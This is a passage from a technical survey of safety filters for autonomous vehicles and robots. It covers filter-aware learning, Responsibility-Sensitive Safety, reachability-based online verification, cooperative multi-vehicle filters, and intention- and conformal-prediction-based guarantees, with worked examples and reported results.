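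One method adds value calibration and guidance from the filter to ordinary training. A critic trained on recorded data can overrate commands that are rare in that data, so designers often make it pessimistic, but it may then underrate good driving that the policy has already learned. Calibration reduces the pessimism when the critic's estimate falls below the return that the recorded driving achieved. For guidance, the policy learns to imitate the filter's corrections, and another network predicts how often the filter will have to step in later, so that the policy can avoid those situations. The guidance weakens as the predicted interventions become rarer.

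The table shows results from simulated roads with obstacles. A run counts as a safe success if the car reaches its destination without colliding, leaving the road or committing any other safety violation.

| Policy | Return, corrections off | Safe success, corrections off | Correction rate, corrections on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 309.1 | 70% | 3.3% |
| Imitation, then task reward alone | 278.2 | 42% | 37.1% |
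| Strongest rival learning method | 343.5 | 96% | 2.7% |
| Full method of Li and colleagues | 352.3 | 100% | 0.7% |
| Fixed controller, no learning | 350.0 | 100% | – |

The policy in the second row shows most clearly what can go wrong. It started as the imitator in the first row and apparently trained behind the filter, yet it became a much worse driver without the filter and needed over ten times as many corrections. Dependence on the filter may not be the only cause, because this policy also lacked calibration and errors in its critic could have ruined it. The rival in the third row did well without any guidance from the filter, so training behind a filter does not always make a policy dependent on it. When Li and colleagues removed the imitation of corrections from their own method, safe success fell to 86%. It fell to 92% without either the predictor or the calibration.

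The policy got its perfect score on the same 20 road layouts it had trained on, and the fixed controller got almost the same return without any learning. Li and colleagues also tested a physical ground vehicle, again with the corrections off. The policy succeeded in all 20 trials on each of two courses it had trained on, and in 19 of 20 on a new course. Twenty trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14%, so these results don't justify removing the filter from a real car.

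CBF-RL, which Li and colleagues mention as related work, aims to make the filter unnecessary after training. It filters commands during training and adds a reward based on the barrier function, so that the policy learns to satisfy the barrier constraint on its own.

### Blending instead of switching

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, blame some of the trouble on abrupt overrides. When a filter switches to its fallback, the executed command no longer depends on the policy at all, so the result gives the policy little information about how to improve. Their method, AutoSafe, executes a blend,

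u = (1 − λ) u_task + λ u_safe,

where u_safe comes from a conventional safe controller. The weight λ rises from 0 deep inside the safe set to 1 at its boundary:

λ = (e^(p(1 − m)) − 1) / (e^p − 1).

Here m is the safety margin, scaled to run from 1 to 0, and p sets how late the safe controller takes over. Halfway to the boundary, λ is 0.38 if p is 1 and 0.18 if p is 3. The algorithm learns p along with the policy. Blending also shrinks the random variation in the policy's commands, so the learner explores less as it nears the boundary.

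Blending a safe command with an unsafe one can produce an unsafe command. AutoSafe therefore switches completely to the safe controller at the boundary, and any safety guarantee comes from this switch.

The comparison covered four simulated tasks, none of which involved driving. The table shows the average return over five runs, with the number of safety violations in brackets.

| Method | Cart-pole | Blood glucose | Quadrotor | Four-legged robot |
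|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 478.6 (74.4) | −155.0 (24.4) | 0.6 (2,437) | 601.5 (1,896) |
| Simplex switching | 384.5 (0) | −124.0 (0) | 17.5 (50) | 1,880.5 (0.2) |
| Barrier projection | 448.2 (43.8) | −143.4 (13.4) | 132.4 (877) | 12.9 (17,502) |
| AutoSafe | 477.7 (0) | −131.2 (0) | 740.8 (0) | 2,015.2 (0) |

AutoSafe was the only method with no violations on any task, but it achieved a clearly higher return only on the quadrotor. Simplex switching did slightly better on glucose, and results on the four-legged robot varied too much between runs to tell the two methods apart. A valid barrier would not have allowed 17,502 violations, so the third row mostly shows how badly a filter can perform when its barrier does not fit the machine.

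A smaller experiment isolates the effect of switching. A cart had to balance a pole while moving to a target, but the safe controller always steered the cart back to the centre. When the target was 10 or 20 cm from the centre, the switching filter's interventions stopped declining after about 20,000 steps, and the errors of the policy's critic grew sharply. With blending, the interventions kept declining.

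### Editing a policy that already drives well

Many driving networks have already learned from large amounts of human driving, and retraining them for safety can damage what they do well. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, leave the original network unchanged and train a second one to correct it. They divide the states into those from which the original policy would stay safe forever, those from which it would eventually fail but a correction could still bring the car back to the first group, and those from which no correction could. The edited policy is

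π_edited(x) = π(x) + g(x) δ(x),

where π is the original policy, δ is the learned correction and g is a gate that is either 0 or 1. The gate opens only in recoverable states and closes once the original policy can drive safely again. The filters in earlier sections protect a safe set that belongs to the fallback. Here the safe set belongs to the task policy itself, and the correction only has to return the car to it.

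Guan and Li tested the edit on 1,708 scenarios from nuPlan, a collection of recorded city driving. The original policy collided or left the road in 244 of them. For comparison, they retrained the whole network by reinforcement learning on the same unsafe training data.

| Policy | Unsafe scenarios repaired | Safe scenarios made unsafe | Unsafe in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 244 |
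| Retrained | 111 of 244 | 593 of 1,464 | 726 |
| Edited | 117 of 244 | 13 of 1,464 | 140 |

Retraining repaired nearly as many scenarios as editing, but it broke so many others that the total number of failures tripled. The headline 48% reduction in safety incidents leaves out 13 new failures, and including them lowers the reduction to 43%. In scenarios that were already safe, the gate was open 1.2% of the time, and average driving scores changed by less than half a point out of 100.

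Guan and Li prove that the edited policy is safe from every recoverable state, but they assume that the car's motion is exactly predictable and that the boundaries between the groups of states are known. In the tests, neural networks estimated those boundaries, and more than half of the unsafe scenarios stayed unsafe.

In one recorded scenario, a car pulled out from the side as the controlled car approached a red light. Under the original policy, the controlled car slowed down and collided with it. The edited policy made three corrections, each lasting less than a second, and the controlled car got past by speeding up. Guan and Li then replayed the scenario with one correction missing at a time. The cars collided again when either the first or the second was missing. When the third was missing, the controlled car still got past, but the gap shrank from 53 cm to 45 cm.

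## Guarantees that assume limits on what others will do

The obstacle in the running example never moves, so the filter only has to account for what its own car can do. Most obstacles on the road and in the air have a driver or pilot whose intentions the filter can't observe. At 20 m/s, a 30 m gap to the car ahead is ample if that car keeps its speed, but too short if it stops instantly.

A robust guarantee treats other people's choices as part of the disturbance, and it covers only the disturbances the designer allowed for. Wide bounds on other people's behaviour make the guarantee strong but can leave the car unable to move. The car can drive normally under narrower bounds, but the proof doesn't rule out a crash caused by someone who exceeds them.

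### Anything physically possible

The most cautious assumption is that others may do anything their vehicles are physically capable of. A proof based on this assumption needs no theory of human behaviour and holds even if another driver is drunk, asleep or trying to cause a crash.

The problem is that the range of positions another car could reach grows quickly. If the car can accelerate at up to 5 m/s² in any direction, its possible positions after t seconds fill a circle of radius 5t²/2 around the point it would reach at constant velocity. The radius is 2.5 m after one second, 10 m after two and 22.5 m after three. The car in the running example needs roughly three seconds to stop, and by then the circle is 45 m across, which is wider than most roads.

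Suppose two cars approach each other on a two-lane road at 20 m/s each, and will pass with 1.7 m between their sides. Either could swerve across that gap in about 0.8 seconds, during which they get 33 m closer. Braking doesn't help, because the oncoming car could also hit a stationary one. A filter that had to guard against any such swerve could therefore never let the car meet oncoming traffic. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives a similar example of a car surrounded by other cars on a highway. It can't stop one of them from hitting it, and the only way to rule out such situations is to stay in the parking lot.

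A designer can weaken the requirement so that the car only has to be at rest by the time anyone hits it, but merging is still hard. Suppose the car joins a motorway at 20 m/s, can brake at 6 m/s², and must allow for the driver behind accelerating at 3 m/s² and the driver ahead braking at 8 m/s². It needs 50 m behind it and more than 8 m in front, or a gap of about 63 m including its own length. If the traffic is moving at the same speed with two seconds between cars, the gaps are only 40 m, so the car never merges.

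In what roboticists call the *freezing robot problem*, a robot works out everywhere the people around it could go, finds that every path might lead to a collision, and stops. According to Hsu and colleagues, this was common in the early years of robots that move among people, and prototype self-driving cars sometimes took the off-ramp because they could not find a safe merge onto a moderately busy highway. Stopping may itself be unsafe, especially in a lane of moving traffic.

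### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Human drivers avoid freezing by assuming that others will behave reasonably. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye built this assumption into a mathematical model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS is an interpretation of the duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid harming others. It formalises five rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on the right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

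The first rule requires a safe following distance. In the worst case that the model considers, the car ahead brakes at a_max, the hardest braking that a driver should have to expect. The car behind takes ρ seconds to respond and accelerates at a_accel in the meantime. It then brakes at a_min, the gentlest braking that the rule allows, until it stops. If the rear car starts at speed v_r and the front car at v_f, the rear car needs a gap of

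d = v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + a_accel ρ)² / (2 a_min) − v_f² / (2 a_max),

or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance that the rear car covers while responding, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the front car.

Comparing where the cars stop is enough, because the gap between them is smallest either at the start or at the end. The model assumes that a_min is smaller than a_max, so once the rear car is at least as fast as the front car, it remains at least as fast and the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

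Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, and the rear car takes 1 second to respond, accelerating at 2 m/s² during that time. It covers 21 m in that second and reaches 22 m/s. Braking at 4 m/s², it needs another 60.5 m to stop, while the front car, braking at 8 m/s², stops in 25 m. The safe distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m. The table shows how this distance changes when one assumption is varied at a time.

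| Assumption | Safe distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| Values above | 56.5 m |
| Car ahead can stop instantly | 81.5 m |
| Car ahead can brake at 10 m/s² | 61.5 m |
| Response takes 0.5 s | 40.4 m |
| Car behind brakes at 6 m/s² or harder | 36.3 m |

These distances determine how much traffic a road can carry. With cars 4.5 m long, a lane carries about 1,200 cars an hour with gaps of 56.5 m, but only about 840 with gaps of 81.5 m. The rule of thumb from the cruise-control example, a gap in metres of half the speed in km/h, gives 36 m and about 1,800 cars an hour.

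A filter can use the safe distance as its monitor. While the gap exceeds this distance, the task policy is unrestricted. Once the gap becomes too small, the car may not accelerate harder than a_accel for the next ρ seconds, and after that it must brake at a_min or harder until the gap is safe again. By induction, a car that always responds this way never hits the car ahead, provided that the car ahead never brakes harder than a_max or reverses. With several cars nearby, the filter computes a separate acceleration limit for each and applies the strictest. This keeps the computation small, and it works because the rules never require a car to speed up for one neighbour while braking for another.

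RSS also defines a safe sideways distance, which lets cars pass oncoming traffic. Suppose each car may accelerate sideways at up to 0.2 m/s² during a one-second response time, and must then slow its sideways motion at 0.8 m/s² or more. Each drifts at most 12.5 cm towards the other, so they need 25 cm between them, plus a small allowance for normal weaving. Cars that pass 1.7 m apart easily meet this requirement.

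Two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthways and sideways, and whichever distance became unsafe last determines who has to respond. If a driver cuts in from the next lane, the sideways distance becomes unsafe last, so that driver must stop moving across. A driver who comes up too fast from behind in the same lane must brake.

### Not causing a crash and not being in one

Under the model, a car that follows these rules never causes a collision, but it can still be in one. For example, it can be hit while waiting at a red light if the driver behind doesn't brake. The proof doesn't limit how often this happens, so a car could follow every rule and still have a poor accident record.

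When another driver fails to respond properly, the fifth rule requires the car to take evasive action if it can find a manoeuvre that works without breaking its obligations to anyone else. The car plans this manoeuvre by assuming that the other car will carry on as it is, and the rule does not guarantee that the manoeuvre will prevent a collision.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that no model can guarantee more on a road shared with people. They also prove that there are no collisions if everyone follows the rules. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) points out that if a policy never assigned blame to anyone, those who followed it would never be blamed, but it would not prevent any accidents either. A useful policy must also assign blame to at least one party in every collision. The rules meet this requirement because a collision can happen only if somebody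 breaks one.

Critics object both to the numbers and to the assumption of good behaviour. A driver can't tell how hard the car ahead can brake. If it brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the expected 8, and the car behind is 56.5 m away and does the least the rule allows, they collide at about 6 m/s. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that the proof fails in this case, but reply that a very large a_max would stop traffic from flowing, so regulators should choose the values, with different ones for robots and humans and for dry and icy roads. The rear car can also brake harder than the minimum. At 6 m/s², it would have avoided this crash with 15 m to spare.

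Choosing the numbers is partly a social question. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the model as permitting assertive driving and forbidding aggressive driving, and what counts as aggressive depends on what a society accepts. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, covers safety models in general. For common driving situations, it lists which aspects of other road users' behaviour a model must bound, such as how hard the car ahead may brake. It does not set the values, so two companies can follow it and still keep very different distances.

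Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, object that RSS can't give strong guarantees, because real drivers may not follow its common-sense rules, and that it has no formal specification a computer could check a planned path against. A later paper, *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), partly answers the second objection. It formalizes the longitudinal rules and proves that they prevent collisions, using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software and physical motion. The first objection is harder to answer, but it also applies to Pek and Althoff's own method, which assumes that other road users obey the law.

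### Checking a plan against every legal move

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, aim for what they call *legal safety*, meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as other road users obey the traffic rules. RSS uses fixed formulas for pairs of cars, whereas this method computes the parts of the road that others could legally reach and plans an escape that avoids them. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, tested an earlier form of the method on an automated car at Carnegie Mellon University.

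The method works as follows on each planning cycle:

1. An ordinary planner, which can be a neural network, proposes a path based on what others will most likely do.
2. The software computes the area that each road user could legally occupy at each moment over the next few seconds.
3. It finds the *time-to-react*, the last moment on the proposed path at which the car could still provably escape by braking or swerving.
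4. From that moment on, it plans a *fail-safe trajectory*, which avoids all of those areas and ends in a state where the car can remain safe, such as standing still in a permitted place.

The car follows the proposed path only if every step succeeds. Otherwise it continues with the last plan that passed, including its fail-safe trajectory. The safety proof uses the same induction as for predictive safety filters. In the running example, the time-to-react is the third of a second before the car leaves its safe set.

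Assuming that others obey traffic law rules out many of the positions they could physically reach. In Pek and Althoff's experiments, the software assumed that other cars accelerate at no more than 5 m/s² and drive at no more than 13.9 m/s (50 km/h), and that pedestrians move at up to 2 m/s. It also ignored cars behind in the same lane, because the law requires them to keep their distance. If someone breaks a rule, the software can adjust its prediction to that person's behaviour. But the guarantee covers only legal behaviour, so a driver who cuts in illegally can still cause a collision.

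Pek and Althoff tested the software in 127 experiments with a BMW 7 Series. In one, they put a foam car in the BMW's path and used a planner designed to choose random speeds and swerve from side to side. The planner accelerated the BMW to about 10 m/s without reacting to the foam car, and the fail-safe trajectory stopped the BMW just in front of it. In another, a simulated car 45 m ahead cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. Pek's *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (2020) describes a variant in which the software could not use the shoulder. The simulated car started 54 m ahead, and the BMW braked instead of swerving.

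None of the experiments ended in a collision. They show that a real car can follow these emergency paths, but they are weaker evidence about traffic, because the moving cars existed only in the BMW's software and the pedestrian was a foam figure with simulated movements. For safety reasons, Pek tested busier situations only in simulation. These tests used traffic recorded in Munich and covered a left turn at a junction, lane changes and pedestrians stepping into the road. In the Technical University of Munich's *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, Althoff concludes from the team's simulations that the software does not make the car drive worse. But people in a recording move the same way whatever the simulated car does, so such tests can't show how they would have reacted to it.

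Pek and Althoff also measured how often the filter would intervene in ordinary driving. A person drove a 17 km route between Unterschleißheim and Munich four times in afternoon traffic, twice in each direction, and the software later checked the driver's commands against the recordings. On the drive with the most interventions, it rejected 101 of 6,157 commands, or 1.64%. Pek and Althoff examined each rejection by hand and judged 47 justified.

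| Reason for the rejection | Number | Justified |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the car ahead | 26 | Yes |
| Uncertain information about the surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Yes |
| Software did not know the right-of-way rules | 33 | No |
| Optimiser failed to find an existing solution | 14 | No |
| Another car drove off the map into a parking area | 7 | No |

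The longest unjustified intervention lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by about 30%. The 101 rejections during the drive of about 23 minutes come to more than four a minute, but several often belong to the same event, as with the seven caused by the parking car. Most of the unjustified rejections came from the missing right-of-way rules, so a more complete model of the law would make the filter less cautious. Prediction and planning together took about 36 milliseconds per cycle.

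### When every vehicle takes a share

If both cars in an encounter have filters, each filter can rely on what the other will do, provided they share a rule for how much of the avoidance each will do. Collision-avoidance systems on airliners already coordinate by radio, so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. Without such a rule on the road, two cars whose filters assume worst-case behavior from each other keep more space between them than they need, and two cars whose filters each assume the other will give way may crash.

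*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) presents a filter that works in this way. Every vehicle broadcasts its state and route ten times a second. The fallback is full braking along the route. For each nearby vehicle, the filter predicts where that vehicle and its own would go if both braked now, and finds the smallest distance between them. On each cycle, the two vehicles may together use up only a certain fraction of the distance beyond a required clearance of 10 cm.

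The vehicles divide this allowance, and the one approaching the other gets the larger share. Suppose one car is 20 m behind another in the same lane, and braking now would leave them 3 m of spare margin. If they may use half of it, they have 1.5 m to share. The formula gives the rear car 84%, or 1.26 m, and the front car 0.24 m. Each filter then considers the commands that stay within its vehicle's share and picks the one closest to what its policy proposed.

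The vehicles don't need to exchange their planned commands. As long as each stays within its share, at least half of the spare margin remains. Full braking uses none of a vehicle's share, so each filter always has a safe command. An older method also gives each car half of the allowance but measures its movement relative to where the other car would be if that other car braked. If neither car brakes, the two movements together can exceed the allowance. Xu and colleagues avoid this by measuring both movements along the same fixed direction.

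Thirty trained policies first ran in simulation without a filter, on maps of a real roundabout and a real junction in Aachen. Each policy had trained on one of the two maps, with one of three rewards for safe driving.

| Basis of the safety reward | Collisions per km, training map | Collisions per km, new map |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.86 | 1.27 |
| Barrier condition for the next step | 0.71 | 1.61 |
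| Whether braking would still prevent a collision | 0.05 | 0.59 |

The best reward nearly eliminated collisions on the map where the policies had trained, but not on the other map. Xu and colleagues then compared filters on ten policies from an early stage of training, which were more dangerous. They tested each filter in 60 runs, each lasting one simulated minute, with 12 or 16 vehicles. The table shows a selection of the results. The guarantee no longer holds when braking along the planned routes would not keep every vehicle safe.

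| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs in which the guarantee lapsed | Switches to full fallback per 1,000 vehicle-steps | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 | – | – |
| One-step barrier, exact vehicle shapes | 0.61 | 60 | – | 8.0 ms |
| Best older one-step barrier | 0.25 | 60 | – | 15.8 ms |
| Older barrier based on braking | 0 | 14 | 3.3 | 15.5 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0 | 65.7 | 12.3 ms |
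| New barrier, one central computer | 0 | 0 | 7.4 | 80.6 ms |
| New barrier, shared between vehicles | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 12.6 ms |

The one-step barriers failed because they let a car keep its speed until even full braking was not enough, as in the 5 m clearance example in the section on barrier functions. Every collision under these filters followed a step in which the optimisation had no solution. Model predictive shielding was as safe as the new filter but switched to full braking 20 times as often. With the new filter, over a third more vehicles completed their routes than with no filter, because no journey ended early in a collision.

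Sharing the work also keeps the computation fast. As the number of vehicles on the roundabout rose from 2 to 50, the shared filter's average time per step rose from 3.3 to 8.0 milliseconds. The central version took longer than the 100 milliseconds available once there were 20 vehicles.

Xu and colleagues also replaced 1,264 recorded human-driven vehicles on the roundabout with filtered ones, using policies given further training with the filter active. There were no collisions over 115 km, and the median travel time fell from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds, mostly because the vehicles entered the roundabout sooner. Human drivers were more likely than not to enter ahead of the next car on the roundabout only if it was at least 3.9 seconds from the point where their paths met, compared with 1.4 seconds for the policies. The filter has no right-of-way rule, so it allows an entry that forces the other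 car to brake, as long as braking is certain to prevent a collision.

This guarantee holds only if the other car has the same filter. Suppose a person is driving on the roundabout at 8.8 m/s and is 1.4 seconds, or about 12 m, from that point. A driver who takes one second to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs more than 15 m to stop. A gap that is provably safe between two equipped cars could therefore lead to a crash with a human driver.

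The proof fails for any pair that includes an unequipped vehicle, because that vehicle doesn't announce its route and nothing keeps it within its share. Two equipped cars can still avoid each other, since the argument treats each pair separately, but even one unequipped vehicle invalidates the theorem that nobody on the road will collide. A lost or delayed message can also invalidate it, because the proof assumes perfect communication. Xu and colleagues leave traffic with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians to future work. Until then, an equipped car needs another safety rule, with larger gaps, for everyone who isn't connected.

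## Guarantees that rest on predicting others' intentions

A filter that guards against every legal move other people could make slows the vehicle even for those who have no intention of getting in the way. The filter can save time by instead estimating what each person will do next from what they have done so far, and guarding only against the more likely moves. Its safety proof then depends on the estimate as well as on the physics.

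### Estimating what a pedestrian will do

No sensor can observe an intention, so the filter keeps a *belief*, which gives each possible intention a probability. After each observation, it revises the belief by Bayes' rule:

new b(θ) = P(action | θ) × b(θ) / total.

Here θ is an intention, and P(action | θ) is the probability that someone with that intention would take the action the sensors just recorded. The total sums the same product over all intentions, so the new probabilities add up to 1.

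Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 60 m from a crossing where a pedestrian is standing. The initial probability is 30% that the pedestrian will cross and 70% that they will wait. In any half-second, someone about to cross has an 80% chance of stepping towards the road, and someone who is waiting has a 10% chance. If the pedestrian steps forward, the probability of crossing rises to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.07), or 77%. If the pedestrian stands still, it falls to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.63), or 9%, and another half-second of standing still lowers it to 2%.

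The car is now 40 m away, and a filter that ignores intentions with a probability below 5% lets it hold its speed. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is 30 m away, the car can't stop in time. The arithmetic was right, but the behaviour model's assumption that the two half-seconds of standing still are independent evidence may have been wrong, because both may belong to a single pause to check for traffic.

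### Ignoring unlikely actions

In *Deception Game*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give each type of person a set of possible actions, and prove that this kind of filter is safe as long as the other person only takes actions that belong to a type with a probability of at least ε. They compute the reachability value function over the belief as well as the physical state, and the computation accounts for types that fall below ε and count again as soon as their probability recovers. The fallback can also steer the car so that the person's response reveals their type.

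The condition, called the *inference hypothesis*, is that the person's next action always belongs to some type that the belief gives a probability of at least ε. If it holds, the guarantee is robust. The pedestrian who stepped out when the belief gave crossing a probability of only 2% would have violated this condition. Setting ε to zero removes the condition and brings back the worst-case filter.

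They tested the idea in 1,000 simulated encounters between a car and a person either walking or riding a Segway. The problem had only five variables, so they could solve the game accurately on a grid. The threshold was 20%, but in a second set of runs the person could also take actions from types with probabilities as low as 5%, which violated the hypothesis.

| What the car plans for | Failures, hypothesis holds | Average time, hypothesis holds | Failures, hypothesis broken |
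|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest type only | 11% | 4.5 s | 16.4% |
| All types now above 20% | 3.1% | 5.2 s | 3.7% |
| Every type | 0% | 6.3 s | 0% |
| Types above 20%, with future changes in belief | 0% | 4.7 s | 3.3% |

The new policy took a quarter less time than the worst-case policy, which plans for every type, and was just as safe while the hypothesis held. When the hypothesis failed, only the worst-case policy stayed safe.

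### Widening the prediction when the model errs

The list of intentions may also be incomplete. A pedestrian may walk round a puddle or head for a door that the designer left out. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, deal with this by estimating how well the model is predicting at the moment. In their model, the probability of an action u is proportional to

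e^(βQ(u)),

where Q(u) measures how well the action serves the person's presumed goal. Cognitive scientists usually read β as a measure of how rational the person is, but Fisac and colleagues use it as a measure of confidence in the model. A large β puts nearly all the probability on the direct route, while a β near zero makes every action about equally likely. The robot keeps a belief over β and updates it by Bayes' rule.

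Suppose a person can step straight ahead or sideways, and stepping sideways scores one unit worse. The robot assigns 99% probability to β = 10 and 1% to β = 0.05. The chance of a sideways step is about one in 22,000 under the first value and 49% under the second. A single sideways step therefore lowers the probability of β = 10 from 99% to below 1%, and the predicted positions spread out in all directions.

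Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them with a simulated quadcopter flying nearby. In some of the walks, people went round a coffee spill that was missing from the quadcopter's model. With adaptive confidence, the quadcopter kept further from these people than with confidence fixed high or low, and reached its goal sooner. But confidence falls only after a person has done something unexpected, so if someone walks steadily along the pavement and then turns into the road, the prediction is narrowest just before the turn.

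The early versions were also slow, which limited how fast a robot could move. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that simulates many possible futures in parallel on a graphics processor. It makes predictions 125 times a second, about 300 times faster than an equivalent method on an ordinary processor, and has been used to steer a real robot among several people.

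### Limiting the chance of a collision

A probabilistic prediction can show how likely a plan is to fail, but it can't show that the plan is safe. Designers therefore impose a *chance constraint*, which requires the probability of a collision over the whole plan to stay below a limit. Fisac and colleagues set the limit at 1%. If the predicted probabilities are right and the calculation is exact, at most 1% of such plans end in a collision.

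Fisac and colleagues approximate the collision risk of a whole plan by its highest risk at any single moment, because the exact risk takes too long to compute. For a plan with ten moments of 1% risk each, the approximation gives 1%. That is correct if the same 1% of possible futures causes the collision every time, but if the ten risks are independent, the total is 9.6%. They acknowledge that the approximation is optimistic, and rely on frequent replanning to correct it. Lu and colleagues use a looser rule in one of their planners. It adds a large cost to any point where the collision probability is 10% or more, but the planner can still choose such a point if every other path has a higher cost.

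Even an exact calculation can make the risk look too low when the prediction is vague. *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (2017) describes this problem, called *probability dilution*. Beyond a certain point, greater uncertainty about two satellites' positions lowers the calculated probability that they will collide. The same can happen with a small drone that must stay out of a 30 cm square around a walker. If the walker is equally likely to be anywhere within 50 cm of a point, the risk of flying over that point is about 11%. If the model only places the walker within 3 m of the point, the calculated risk is 0.3%, and the drone may fly straight over it. A worst-case filter avoids this problem because more uncertainty can only make it more cautious.

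### Turning past errors into a bound

Conformal prediction avoids the need for correct probabilities. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, combine it with any predictor of pedestrian paths, including a neural network, and tested it at a simulated junction full of pedestrians. The method has three steps:

1. Collect recorded walks that the predictor did not train on, and note the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions in each.
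2. Sort these errors. With 99 walks and a target of 90%, take the 90th smallest as the radius r.
3. Plan a path that stays at least r, plus the usual clearance, from every predicted position.

The next walk's error is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. If it is, the pedestrian stays within r of the prediction throughout the plan. A bad predictor makes r larger and the car slower, but the guarantee is the same. In an example with a robot and several pedestrians, *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) reports that 973 of 1,000 test trajectories stayed inside the predicted regions.

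The 90% is an average over many sets of recordings and many new walks, so the rate may be far lower for a particular group, such as children. The proof also requires the new walk to be *exchangeable* with the recorded ones, meaning that their order doesn't affect the probabilities. Drift in behaviour breaks this condition, so a radius based on summer recordings may be too small on an icy pavement. *When Environments Shift* (2026) proposes regions that remain valid under distribution shift. Adaptive conformal prediction enlarges the radius after each miss and shrinks it after successes. This keeps the long-run share of misses near the target but doesn't bound the risk in any single encounter.

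### When people react to the car

The car can also change people's behaviour. If engineers record pedestrians near a slow car and use the resulting small radius to let the car drive faster, the pedestrians will move differently and the recordings will no longer represent their behaviour. Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, calls this endogenous distribution shift.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much coverage is lost when a pedestrian reacts to the car. The simulated pedestrian moved away from the car, but the predictor assumed steady walking. Ordinary conformal prediction used walks recorded without any reaction to the car to set an error radius of about 0.54 m. This radius was meant to cover 90% of walks, but almost none of the new walks stayed within it. Measuring the errors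 again after each change of plan also gave coverage near zero at first, because each radius came from behaviour under the previous plan.

Their repair adds a margin for how far a change of plan could shift people's movements. If the old radius is r and the newly measured one is a smaller value q, the next radius is

(q + κr)/(1 + κ),

where κ describes how strongly a change in the radius affects people's movements. In a second test, with drones, r was 8 m, q was 1.31 m and κ was 0.6, so the radius shrank only to 3.8 m in the first round. It reached about 1 m after a few more. The pedestrian's radius settled at 0.78 m, with coverage at the target throughout.

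The repair works only if the initial radius is already safe and there is a known limit on how sharply people react. Someone who freezes in front of a car or suddenly runs may exceed any such limit. The drone test was also easy because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions. Even the methods without a valid guarantee had no collisions.

### A certificate that counts wrong guesses

*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, June 2026) combines conformal prediction with a filter of the *Deception Game* type. A car has to pass someone crossing the road, who may be on foot or on a Segway and may be heading for any of nine places. The walker can move at up to 2 m/s in either direction across the road, and the rider at up to 8 m/s in one direction. Including the car's belief about the person, the problem has 18 variables, far too many to solve on a grid. Hu therefore used reinforcement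 learning to train neural networks for the value function and the fallback against an opponent that tried to cause a failure. The opponent learned to deceive the car by keeping its belief close to even, so that the car could not tell in time which type it faced.

In 1,000 random trials against this opponent, the car with the filter stayed safe in 94.3% and completed the task in 99.8%. With a baseline trained the same way but using only the physical state, it stayed safe in 77.7% and completed the task in 37.6%. These completion rates seem to count every run that did not time out, even those that ended in failure. *Deception Game* reports the same failure rates for this scenario, and gives safe completion rates of 94.1% for the belief-space filter and 15.4% for the baseline.

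The version of worst-case planning solved on a grid never failed, so the baseline's poor record does not mean that worst-case planning is less safe in principle. The baseline used a network to approximate a harder game in which the opponent could do anything at any time. When Hu and colleagues allowed the opponent to break the inference hypothesis, the belief-space filter failed in 36.4% of trials and the baseline in 8.1%.

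A guarantee that assumes the hypothesis is therefore fragile. Hu's certificate does not need to assume that the guesses about the person are right, because it counts the failures that wrong guesses cause. Hu drew 20,000 starting situations that the value network rated as safe, simulated ten seconds of each, and counted every failure, whatever its cause. From the 438 failures, a standard statistical bound certifies a safety rate of at least 97.34%, with at most a one-in-100,000 chance that the bound is wrong.

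Inference went wrong in only 475 of these runs, but those runs accounted for 338 of the 438 failures. Hu therefore trained a separate network to predict from the starting situation whether inference would work. The situations that pass this test form the *trusted inference region*. In 20,000 new runs that started inside it, there were 107 failures, which raised the certified rate to 99.21%. On the road, the car would check at the start of an encounter whether it was in this region and, if not, hand control to the driver or to a more cautious filter. Part of the improvement comes from excluding difficult cases, about 4.7% of them in a test of the network. To certify the same rate without the network, Hu had to require a higher safety score at the start, which excluded many more.

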